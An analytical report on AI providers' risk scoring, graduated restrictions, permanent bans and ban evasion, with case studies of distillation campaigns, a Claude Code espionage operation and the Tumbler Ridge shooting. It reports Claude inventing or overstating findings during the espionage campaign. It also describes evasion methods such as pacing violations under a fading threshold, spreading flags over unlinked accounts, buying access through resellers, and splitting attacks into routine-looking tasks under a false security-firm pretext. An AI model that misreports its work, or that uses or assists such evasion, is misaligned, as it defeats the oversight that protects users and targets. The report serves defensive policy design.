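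The weight of a flag should also depend on how cautious the monitor is. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5.1's classifiers would block some harmless requests in exchange for a wider safety margin. OpenAI reported that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those for earlier models. If a cautious monitor flags 60% of abusers and 12% of honest users in a week, each flag multiplies the odds that a user is an abuser by only 5, and even four independent flags raise the probability to just 6%. Such a monitor may be a good way to block single requests, but the provider shouldn't ban users based on its flags alone.

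### Scoring accounts, people and organisations

A score attached to one account doesn't reflect what the same person does on other accounts. Linking the accounts can solve this, so that forty blocked requests spread over twenty accounts appear in a single record. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it may ban a user's other accounts as well as the offending one, and try to stop the user from opening more.

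If the provider links two accounts by mistake, an honest person gets a stranger's risk history. A shared payment card is fairly strong evidence that two accounts have the same owner. Linking accounts because they share a university network could wrongly connect thousands of students. The provider could run an extra check on the basis of a weak link, but require a much stronger link before it extends a ban to another account.

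An organisation's score has to take account of its size. Suppose a tutoring app built on the model has 50,000 students, and the monitor flags one in 10,000 of them each week. The app collects about five flags a week, enough to make an individual's account look almost certainly abusive. The provider could divide the number of flags by the number of students, but one dangerous user would then barely change the average. Scoring each student separately is better, but the provider needs to know which student sent each request.

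OpenAI makes this possible by letting developers attach a safety identifier to requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to create the identifier by hashing each user's email address or username. Hashing turns the address or name into a code that is the same each time but doesn't reveal who the user is. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can use a session identifier instead. The scheme is optional, and the developer has to maintain it. For example, an identifier sent with text requests doesn't carry over to OpenAI's image interface unless the developer sends it there too.

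Using safety identifiers benefits the developer because a flagged user is less likely to interrupt service for everyone else. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily cut off a whole organisation that doesn't use the identifiers. If the organisation does use them, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A customer can appeal to regain access before the seven-day period ends.

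The rules for biology and chemistry are harsher. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that when the company is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier completely and currently has no way to unblock it. A student wrongly flagged over a chemistry question could therefore lose access for much longer than one wrongly flagged over a hacking question, unless the developer issues a new identifier. OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, and developers have a reason to cooperate because OpenAI can still cut off an organisation that has repeated violations.

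Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes these labels to Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. But a person who uses two apps will usually have a different label in each, so they can start with a clean record in the second after losing access to the first.

Some business customers don't let the provider store their prompts. For these customers, OpenAI blocks individual requests in addition to applying its usual thresholds. In August 2026, it also announced a system that monitors for safety without keeping prompts and answers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A provider can keep a score after it deletes the text, but a reviewer then can't reread the request that raised the score, so a mistake is harder to correct.

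### How a score comes down

A user's risk score can fall because old evidence loses its value or because the user behaves well, which is itself evidence against abuse. In the simple model, abusers avoid a flag in 60% of weeks and honest users in 98%, so each week without a flag multiplies the odds that a user is an abuser by about 0.61, and six such weeks nearly cancel one flag.

The credit for clean weeks needs a limit. If the provider multiplied the odds of abuse by 0.61 for every week of a clean year, the user could trigger 11 flags before abuse became more likely than not. An abuser could earn that credit by asking for cooking recipes or by leaving the account unused. Like repeated flags, clean weeks can all have the same cause, so they may not be independent evidence. The provider could count only weeks of active use and cap the total credit.

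Anthropic can remove its filters after a period with "few" or no violations, which is sensible for people whose work will always cause an occasional flag. OpenAI's July rule was stricter for them because each new flag could extend the checks, so a researcher who triggered one every week might have faced checks indefinitely.

A provider may keep a record long after it stops affecting the user. When Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation, Anthropic normally keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It applies the same limits to organisations' data. These limits don't show how long a flag influences decisions. If a flag's weight halved every 90 days, it would have almost none left after two years, though the score could stay on file for another five.

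Verification can also lower a score, by an amount that should depend on what the user proves. Suppose that 80% of honest users and 20% of abusers would complete an identity check. Passing it divides the odds of abuse by four, which doesn't outweigh even one flag. Proof that the user is a professional tester with permission to attack a particular system is much more useful, because the flags alone don't show whether the activity was authorised. It is therefore sensible to respond to a security engineer's flags by inviting them to apply for trusted access. OpenAI continues to monitor the people it approves, which is necessary because someone may steal a verified account.

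### Graduated responses or a single ban threshold

With a single ban threshold, the provider does nothing until the score reaches it, then closes the account. Graduated responses let the provider act earlier with milder measures. Each measure is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the user is an abuser, is greater than its burden on an honest user, multiplied by the chance that the user is honest.

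Suppose the steps have the following values, each counted on top of the step before. The last column uses the simple model, in which every flag is new evidence.

| Step | Further harm prevented if the user is an abuser | Further cost if the user is honest | Chance of abuse needed | Flags needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checks | $100 | $1 | 1% | 2 |
| Stricter refusals | $200 | $30 | 13% | 3 |
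| Ban | $100 | $1,000 | 91% | 4 |

If a ban were the only option, it would prevent $400 of harm from an abuser but cost an honest user $1,031, so it would be worthwhile once the chance of abuse reached 72%. The provider would do nothing about users with three flags, although 44% of them are abusers. With graduated responses, the provider restricts those users. It also needs more certainty before it bans anyone, because the stricter refusals already prevent most of the harm. For example, it would not ban a user with an 80% chance of being an abuser, although a provider that could only ban would do so.

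Graduated responses also suit the security professionals whose repeated flags are uninformative. The true chance that one of them is abusing the model is about 2%, which justifies an extra check but not stricter refusals. This works only if the provider accounts for the correlation between flags, because the simple formula would still escalate these users to a ban. Human review before the most serious steps gives the provider another chance to notice the mistake.

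Under OpenAI's API rules, OpenAI may first hold back an answer while it checks the content, which delays an honest user by a few seconds. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk level gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to GPT-5 if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. A developer can use that time to find the user responsible.

The week also gives an abuser who runs the organisation time to extract what they need or prepare a replacement account before the deadline. Early restrictions warn an abuser that the provider has noticed something. A provider that finds clear evidence of an attack in progress should skip the milder steps.

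Mild restrictions can also last a long time without anyone reviewing them. Users can appeal a ban, but they may not realise they have been restricted if their answers only become slower or less helpful. On its July help page, OpenAI told users that negative feedback on an answer would not immediately remove account-level checks, but that they could contact support if the checks repeatedly blocked clearly harmless work.

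### What should users know about their score?

In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described using Codex to build a tool that let users and administrators export account records from his company's own software. Codex wrote the code without refusing, but about a day later he received an automated warning for cyber abuse. He appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the request or the rule involved. He said he no longer knew how to use Codex for normal work, since many business applications need export tools.

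His account is one-sided, and other readers can't inspect the conversation. But if it is accurate, the warning could not have usefully changed his behaviour, because he could only avoid a whole type of ordinary programming or risk a second flag. Someone replied in the thread that clearer information would be useful and promised to pass on the suggestion, but gave no timeline.

OpenAI's help page became less informative during July. The first version said that recent activity could lead to temporary checks on a whole account. The version from the end of the month, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still explained what a check does but left out account-level checks and how long they last. OpenAI may have changed the system or decided to reveal less about it. A user who read only the later version would have had no reason to suspect that a question about tax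 was answered slowly because of their work on malware the week before.

Providers have some reason to keep their thresholds secret, because an abuser who knows that three flags bring restrictions and that flags fade within three months can plan around both. But a provider can withhold its thresholds and still tell users that their account is restricted, which broad subject caused the restrictions and when it will next review them. This would inform honest users, who may otherwise have no idea, and would tell abusers little that they couldn't infer from refusals.

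### Can a patient abuser stay below the threshold?

An abuser can stay below the threshold of any risk score that fades over time by waiting long enough between violations. Suppose the provider acts when an account has the equivalent of three new flags, and each flag loses half its weight every 90 days. An abuser who triggers one flag every 53 days will never reach the threshold.

At one block every 53 days, an attacker would need more than five years to complete the earlier ten-step attack, in which the monitor blocks about forty requests. By then, the target may have fixed the flaw or a better open-weight model may be available. With a seven-day half-life, the same attack takes about five months. A long half-life therefore protects better against attackers who are willing to wait, but it also restricts mistakenly flagged users for longer.

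Because the history counts only the requests that the monitor flags, patience works much better with a method that the monitor rarely catches. If the monitor blocks only one request in ten, the same ten steps produce about one flag, and no reasonable threshold would stop the abuser. An abuser who splits the forty blocks among twenty unlinked accounts doesn't have to wait.

A persistent risk history is weakest against an abuser who combines individually permissible requests, because each one may go unflagged. The provider has to examine the requests together to find the pattern. OpenAI has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes safeguards that work over a stored period of use for the same reason. These methods require the provider to keep or process far more of what honest users write, which reduces their privacy.

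### When a restriction creates its own evidence

A high risk score can lead to closer monitoring, which produces more flags and raises the score again. Astra's stricter boundary makes this possible, because a higher-risk account can be refused a request that would be acceptable from any other account. If the provider records that refusal, the user appears riskier without having changed their behaviour.

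Suppose that closer monitoring flags 60% of abusers and 8% of honest users each week, compared with 40% and 2% under normal monitoring. Honest users are then flagged four times as often. Each flag is also weaker evidence, because an abuser is only 7.5 times as likely to be flagged as an honest user, down from 20 times. After three such flags, the probability that a user is an abuser is 4%. If the provider still multiplies the odds by 20 for each flag, it will calculate 44%.

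Restrictions can also change how an honest user behaves. OpenAI advises users whose permissible requests are blocked to try again with a narrower request. A security engineer who does this three times leaves a series of similar requests on a sensitive subject, which may resemble the repeated attempts that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. An abuser may leave less evidence by switching accounts as soon as the refusals begin.

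The provider can avoid much of this by running the normal monitor alongside the stricter one and adding only the normal monitor's flags to the score. It could still use the stricter monitor to block requests. Human reviewers could also judge a flagged conversation before they see the account's score, so an earlier mistake doesn't make the new evidence look worse.

To check whether the score is still accurate, the provider could apply the closer monitoring used on high-scoring accounts to a small random sample of low-scoring ones. If this monitoring flags honest accounts in both groups at about the same rate, the extra flags on high-scoring accounts come largely from the monitoring. Closer monitoring can also help the user, since additional context may show that a security engineer owns the system they are testing. Such findings can correct an earlier mistake only if the provider lets monitoring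 lower the score as well as raise it.

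## When should a ban be permanent, and can it be made to hold?

Keeping a banned user out is harder than closing their account, because the provider has to recognise the same person under another name, perhaps years later. OpenAI and Anthropic explain far more about how they close accounts than about how they keep people out.

### Suspension, closure and new accounts

On a help page from November 2026, OpenAI says it may permanently close an account for policy violations or repeated misuse, and distinguishes closures from warnings and temporary safety suspensions. For some violations, it first gives the user a deadline to fix the problem. If OpenAI disables an account because the owner hasn't finished an age or identity check, the restriction lasts only until they do.

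The consumer contracts are vaguer. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let the company suspend or end a user's access, or delete the account, if the user breaks the rules, if the law requires it, or if the use could cause harm. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let Anthropic end access without notice if it believes the user has broken the terms, and a subscriber then gets no refund. Neither contract specifies how long a ban lasts or whether a banned person may open another account. Both forbid users to bypass protective measures, and that rule could cover opening a new account after a ban.

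In other cases, a ban is permanent only in practice. According to Anthropic's *Creating a new account after deletion*, an email address from an account disabled for policy violations can never be used to open another. That rule does not settle whether the owner may open an account with a different address. OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* lets people who deleted their own accounts reuse the address after 30 days, but waiting does not help if OpenAI deactivated the account. In *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the company had refused to consider any more appeals, which would make a ban with no end date permanent.

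OpenAI also has many milder penalties. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, it can stop a user from sharing content or restrict access to a customised version of ChatGPT that the user built, depending partly on the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. Even a user who asks for child sexual abuse material may first receive a warning or a temporary suspension, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). For violence, OpenAI has a "zero-tolerance policy" and aims to revoke access immediately once it confirms a bannable offence. These documents give examples of conduct that can lead to a ban but don't match offences to penalties, so users can't predict which offences will end their access permanently.

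### How far a ban reaches inside an organisation

A ban on an organisation also affects people who did nothing wrong. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company can put a whole organisation on hold, including members whose own accounts are in good standing, because of unusual activity. Those members see the hold when they log in and can request a review.

OpenAI's business agreement lets a customer's affiliates, such as its subsidiaries, share one account and one organisation ID. The customer is then responsible for everything the affiliates do. If OpenAI closed that ID over one subsidiary's misconduct, the entire group could lose access. An affiliate with its own order form gets a separate ID, which protects it from the others' mistakes. But a separate ID could also give a banned parent company another way to get access, unless OpenAI checks who owns the affiliate.

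A ban may also cover only some of an organisation's access. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* describes a company that reportedly lost its Claude Team plan and its administrators' access while its API keys kept working and a renewal bill arrived. Anthropic had not confirmed this account. If it is accurate, the ban stopped employees' ordinary work but still let software send requests in bulk through the API, which is the opposite of what a provider would want after serious abuse.

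### What can a ban attach to?

To enforce a ban after closing an account, a provider has to keep something that identifies the account's owner. The best identifier would be unique to one person and impossible to replace, but every available one lacks at least one of these properties.

| Identifier | How easily a banned person can replace it | Innocent people who may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | In minutes, for free | Few, but a company's domain covers all its staff |
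| Network address | Often changes without any effort | A household, office or university |
| Phone number | Quickly and cheaply in many countries | Family members, or the number's next owner |
| Payment card | In days, often for free | Family members, or colleagues with a company card |
| Device | By buying or borrowing another | A household, library users or a later buyer |
| ID document | In weeks, but the name and date of birth usually stay the same | Almost nobody, unless someone stole or borrowed it |
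| Face | Not at all, but someone else can take the selfie | Twins and lookalikes |

Providers already use some of these identifiers to limit how many accounts one person can hold. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, one number can verify at most three Claude accounts. OpenAI lets one number verify the first API key for up to three accounts, and deleting an account doesn't reset the limit. In early November 2026, OpenAI also began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

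A limit of three allows some sharing within a family, but a ban attached to the same phone number or card blocks everyone who shares it. Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, accepts this drawback. According to its *I deleted a previous account and now can't verify my phone number*, anyone who closes an account, even voluntarily, can never open another, and the company checks phone numbers to enforce the rule. This helps Prolific keep its research data reliable, but someone who inherits a former participant's number may be unable to join.

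Mistaken links can also close established accounts. *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in November 2026 a customer who paid OpenAI $200 a month said the company had closed his account because of a link to another closed account. He denied having had another account, and OpenAI rejected his appeal after about an hour. Outsiders can't tell who was right. A second-hand laptop or a borrowed card could produce such a link, but a customer can't explain it without knowing which identifier matched.

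Faces are the hardest identifier to replace, but using them to enforce bans can wrongly flag many honest applicants. The usual selfie check compares an applicant only with the photo on their ID. To enforce a ban, the provider would have to compare the applicant with everyone it has banned. If it has banned 100,000 people and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about 10% of honest applicants will match someone. Searching only among banned people with the same name and date of birth would remove nearly all these errors, but would miss anyone who returned with another person's ID.

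A provider can use an ID or a face to recognise a banned person only if it collected one before the ban. Most users have not verified their identity, so the provider may have only an email address, a phone number and perhaps a card or device. Even a person who did verify can return through any product that doesn't ask for ID. A ban on a person is therefore strongest for capabilities that always require verification, such as those in the trusted access programmes, while for ordinary chat it mostly delays the person's return.

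A banned person could also buy access from a reseller, which may never tell the developer who the customer is. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) requires companies that act as intermediaries for model access to get approval from 20 November. OpenAI could make approval conditional on keeping out people it has banned, but a reseller that hides its business will not apply for approval.

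### How banned users return

Online platforms have dealt with banned users returning for decades. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) studied Wikipedia, whose moderators keep public records of people they have caught using several accounts. The researchers started with 19,395 groups of accounts, each apparently run by one person or organisation, and merged groups that overlapped. They then looked for accounts created after Wikipedia had banned an earlier account in the same group. They counted only the first such case in each group, which gave them 8,551 cases of ban evasion.

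Half of the evaders created their second account within about five days of the ban. These accounts lasted a median of three and a half days before Wikipedia banned them too, compared with 18 days for the originals. The first ban therefore seems to have disrupted many evaders, although they made more edits per day when they came back. In 32% of cases, the second account lasted longer than the first. The people behind these longer-lasting accounts swore less than before and chose less similar usernames, but returned to the same articles even more than the other evaders did.

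People who later evaded a ban had also been harder to spot before it. Their original accounts lasted a median of 18 days and had edited seven articles, compared with four hours and one article for other banned accounts. If AI users behave similarly, a provider's quickest and easiest bans will fall mostly on people who were less likely to return anyway.

The researchers trained a simple statistical model to recognise returning users by the articles they edited and how they wrote. They left out usernames, which are easy to change. The model compared new accounts with banned ones after only three edits, and it scored a pair run by the same person above a pair run by different people about 85% of the time. This rose to 90% when the new account was already known to be malicious. When an account did belong to an evader, the model nearly always ranked the evader's earlier account at or near the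 top of a list of candidates.

These results are less useful for detecting returning users among ordinary newcomers. An 85% score roughly corresponds to catching two-thirds of returning users while wrongly flagging 15% of everyone else. If one new account in 1,000 belongs to a banned person, then out of 100,000 new accounts the model would flag about 67 returning users and 15,000 honest newcomers. A provider could use such a flag to decide whom to watch or ask for ID, but not to justify a ban. The method works much better once other evidence shows that an account is abusive, because the provider then only has to find out whose it is.

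The study also includes only evaders whom Wikipedia caught. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's estimate that its moderators identify 10% of evaders. Undetected evaders may write more carefully, so the model could perform worse on them. Some may not have abused their new accounts. The researchers excluded anyone who returned and behaved, so the study can't show how many banned people reform.

Other banned users move to another platform. Shiza Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, followed people suspended from Twitter and Reddit who had accounts on Gab, a social network with looser moderation. These users became more active and more toxic on Gab, but had a smaller potential audience. The study covers only people with Gab accounts, so it leaves out those who gave up.

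The main benefit of those bans was the smaller audience. Bans from AI models have no equivalent benefit, because a person who wants help with a scam doesn't need anyone else to be using the same model.

### The case for permanence

The strongest reason to make a ban permanent is that some people have shown intentions too dangerous to risk a second chance. Suppose readmitting someone who sought help with a biological weapon has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to $100 million of harm that they couldn't have caused without the model. The expected harm is $10,000. If access is worth $30 a month to them, ten years of exclusion costs them $3,600, so the ban is worthwhile. Even if half of all such bans were mistakes, the average expected harm would be $5,000, which is still more than $3,600.

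If a spammer has a 30% chance of causing another $500 of harm, the expected harm is $150, or the value of five months of access at the same $30 a month. A permanent ban would therefore cost far more in lost access than it would prevent in harm.

The severe case is also uncomfortable, because the potential harm is large enough to justify excluding many innocent people for life. A provider therefore has good reason to review these bans carefully, even if it would uphold most of them.

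A permanent ban also covers future models. Someone banned for misusing a model in 2026 might be able to do much more damage with one released in 2036. The provider can't yet know how dangerous that model will be, which is an argument for keeping a record of the worst conduct. By then, many jobs may also require access to AI, so the same ban would harm an innocent person much more.

A permanent ban should also deter abuse, but only slightly more than a long suspension would, because the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the penalty. Even a permanent ban may not be enough to prevent violence. OpenAI had banned the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

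### The case for an end date

Mistakes accumulate when bans are permanent. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 people a year, 200 of them wrongly, and never corrects the errors. After ten years, it would be excluding 2,000 innocent people. If each ban lasted five years, the number would never exceed 1,000, and each person could return when their ban expired without having to prove anything.

Even a correct ban can become outdated. A 19-year-old who tried to break into a school's network may be a security engineer at 30. A company can change owners but keep its name and registration number, so a ban on the company could fall on the new owners while the old ones start another firm. Phone numbers and devices also pass to new owners, who often know nothing about the previous owner.

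A permanent ban also gives people little reason to behave well afterwards. A banned person who wants a model only for lawful work has to open an account under false pretences, and the provider may close it even if they follow every other rule. Because the new account appears clean, the provider can't connect it to the person's history. If the person could return openly after a few years, the provider could watch the account more closely and threaten to ban them again.

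A ban can take away more than is needed to keep the person out. 凤凰网科技 reported online complaints that a permanent ban had cut ChatGPT users off from their notes and diaries. A provider can return harmless files without restoring access to the model. Anthropic lets banned consumers log in to delete their accounts and, depending on the violation, export their data.

### How long do exclusions last in payments and banking?

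The payments industry excludes dishonest businesses for a fixed term. Mastercard runs MATCH, a list of merchants that have lost the ability to accept cards, and deletes each entry after five years. A payment company that ends a merchant's contract for one of the reasons Mastercard specifies must add the merchant and its main owners to the list within five days. The reasons include money laundering and excessive fraud, but also bankruptcy and failure to meet a data security standard. Other payment companies must search the list before they accept a new merchant.

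Many payment companies refuse to take the risk of serving a merchant with an entry, although the entry doesn't formally prohibit them from doing so. Mastercard doesn't check whether an entry is accurate, and in most cases only the company that added it can have it removed early. A shop that had too many disputed payments can therefore spend five years struggling to accept cards because of one company's decision. The term is the same whether the merchant laundered money or was only careless.

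Cifas, a British fraud prevention organisation, runs a shared database where entries last for different periods depending on the reason for them. Its members, including banks, insurers and phone companies, use it to record suspected fraud. An entry normally lasts six years if it is for a person's own fraudulent conduct, and 13 months if it warns that they have been impersonated. Members need evidence strong enough to report to the police, but not a conviction. They are supposed to make further checks on an applicant who has an entry, rather than reject them automatically.

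Both systems let people who have caused losses start again. Their example supports fixed-term bans for AI users who commit scams, send spam or resell access. It is less relevant to someone who sought help with a biological weapon. A bank can limit its losses from a readmitted customer by lending less or requiring a deposit, but an AI provider has no comparable way to recover from a mass-casualty attack.

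### Should providers share lists of banned users?

Without a shared list, an abuser can start at each provider with a clean record. In the earlier example, an account lasts ten days on average and earns the abuser $500, so using five providers one after another allows 50 days of abuse and earns $2,500. If the first provider to detect the abuse immediately warned the other four, it would end after about ten days. Sharing would help most against people who keep using the same identity, but it would do little against those who change identities and would not prevent abuse of open-weight models.

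The drawback of sharing bans is that one provider's mistake can spread to the others. Suppose each of five providers wrongly bans one user in 10,000 a year. Someone who uses all five has about a one-in-2,000 chance each year of at least one wrongful ban, whether or not the providers share a list. But if the providers automatically copy each other's bans, that person loses access to all five instead of just one.

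The least careful provider would have the most influence on how many users were wrongly excluded. If one of the five wrongly banned one user in 1,000 and each of the others one in 10,000, that provider would cause about 70% of the wrongful exclusions across the group. Rivals that agreed to refuse the same customers could also face questions under competition law.

AI companies have so far concentrated on sharing information about threats. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about distillation. A provider can use another company's description of an attack to find the same behaviour among its own users,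 without having to trust that company's judgement about any individual.

Sharing identities would be a larger step. Anthropic promises to share identity data only with its fraud prevention partners, except where the law requires disclosure. A shared list of banned people's passports or faces would break that promise as it stands. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use Persona, which might be able to recognise the same person at each company, but Anthropic says its contracts limit its partners to verification and fraud prevention.

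Lantern, a programme that technology companies set up in 2023 to fight child sexual exploitation, is a more cautious model. Participants share signals such as the email addresses and usernames of accounts that broke their child safety rules. Each company treats a signal as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and makes its own decision. AI providers could do the same for a few severe offences. They would also need end dates for entries and a way to withdraw an entry from every provider that had received it, since correcting a record at one company is of little use if others keep the old one.

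### Alternatives to a lifetime ban

A provider can combine at least four penalties, each suited to different conduct, rather than set one length of ban for all abuse.

| Penalty | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban after human review | Defined severe conduct, such as seeking help to kill many people | An uncorrected mistake lasts for life |
| Ban for a fixed term | Scams, spam and resale of access | Some abusers will simply wait |
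| Probation with reduced capabilities | People returning from a fixed term | The provider must keep monitoring them |
| Loss of sensitive capabilities alone | Risky security or biology work without clear malice | Ordinary features remain open to abuse |

A permanent ban is easiest to defend if the provider publishes the offences that lead to one and has a person read the evidence before imposing it. OpenAI already has trained staff assess flagged conversations about violence, taking context into account. Review takes time, but the provider can suspend the account while it decides. Adding a second reviewer would be a small expense for a permanent decision.

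When a fixed-term ban ends, probation is better than immediately restoring full access. For a year, the provider could require ID, apply stricter filters and withhold advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities. The person would then have an account worth keeping, and a banned person with honest plans would have less reason to return in secret. OpenAI's stricter refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts could be used during probation. Strict volume limits would matter more than filters for preventing distillation.

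Removing only the sensitive capabilities suits cases where the provider is unsure what a user intended. A chemist whose questions looked alarming could still use the model to write emails and analyse data, so a mistaken restriction would do them much less harm than a mistaken full ban.

An organisation's penalty should depend on who was responsible. If an employee misused the company's access, the provider could restore it once the company had removed that person and fixed its controls. If the owners directed the abuse, the ban should follow them to their next company and be lifted from the old one when they sell it. The provider therefore has to record the owners when it first verifies the company, because a banned owner has little reason to identify themselves afterwards.

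## What do known cases show about whether these measures stop abuse?

Most of the public evidence about bans and identity checks comes from cases where someone got past them. Anthropic and OpenAI have described several since late 2025, and South Korea tested mandatory identification on its largest websites years earlier. Each case gives some idea of which measure failed and whether a stronger one would have changed the outcome.

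### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
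| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewrites | Data attached to requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | The same kind of data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

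Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, and since September 2025 it had also excluded Chinese-owned companies abroad. The labs bought access from resellers, which spread the requests over large networks of accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

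Individual requests showed little sign of copying. In a typical one, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning, which any business might want. The copying became obvious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people active on their own services.

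Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic learned a lot about the campaign by detecting it early, but this did not stop MiniMax from later releasing the model it had been training.

OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US congressional committee that February, saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

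The largest known campaign came after these accusations. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, the total had risen to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day (Internazionale, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). Some of the increase in the total may be traffic that Anthropic connected to Alibaba only after June.

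An expensive identity check would have affected the two sets of campaigns very differently. At an illustrative price of $600 per usable identity, the 24,000 accounts in the February report would have cost $14.4 million, or about 87 cents per exchange. If Alibaba used only about 3,500 accounts in total, they would have cost $2.1 million, or about 1.4 cents per exchange, which a company training a frontier model could easily afford.

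Identity checks therefore protect poorly against copying unless the provider also limits how much each new account can do. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day per account, Alibaba's operators would have needed 30,000 accounts to send 3 million a day. Many honest developers send thousands of requests a day, so the provider would have to raise the limit for businesses that prove who they are and what they are building. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts.

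A rule against Chinese ownership added little here because Anthropic couldn't identify the owners. The resellers were the weak point. A provider that requires resellers to identify their customers can at least cut off any reseller that refuses.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its evidence in full. The US government supports the general claim. On 8 September, agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). But neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much the copied answers contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, so nobody can say how much the bans slowed the copying companies.

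### Espionage with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software with Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

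Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

The group used Claude even though Anthropic didn't serve China. It also got past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by claiming to work for a legitimate security company and by dividing the attacks into small, routine-looking tasks. Claude couldn't check whether the company was real or had permission to test the targets.

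Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, and added new classifiers to its detection systems, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

The bans interrupted the group's work but couldn't recover anything it had already taken. For organisations the group had already entered, the warning probably helped more than the ban, because they could then look for the intruders and change their passwords. The bans also did not stop state-backed groups in general from using Claude. Such groups appear again among the users in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August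 2026.

A passport check alone would probably not have stopped this group, since a state can supply genuine documents. Anthropic's current Cyber Verification Program is better suited to catching the attackers' lie, because it requires evidence from anyone who claims to run authorised tests for a security company. A state agency could still set up or hijack such a company, but Anthropic would then have a named firm to investigate.

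That protection depends on the model blocking attacks by unverified users. The group's individual tasks looked routine, so a classifier that judged each one separately might have let most of them through. Faster detection would also have helped, because an automated attacker sending one request a second can make 864,000 requests in ten days. A review process designed for human users may be far too slow for that.

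### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, a teenager killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had closed a ChatGPT account of hers eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that it required for a police referral. The RCMP, Canada's national police force, confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

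OpenAI already had a system for recognising people who opened new accounts after a ban for violent activities, but it missed a second account that the shooter had used. The company found that account only after the police released her name, and then gave it to investigators. O'Leary didn't say when the shooter opened the account, what she used it for or why the system missed it. The later discovery suggests that the account contained some detail connected to her name, which OpenAI either hadn't compared with the banned account or couldn't match to it.

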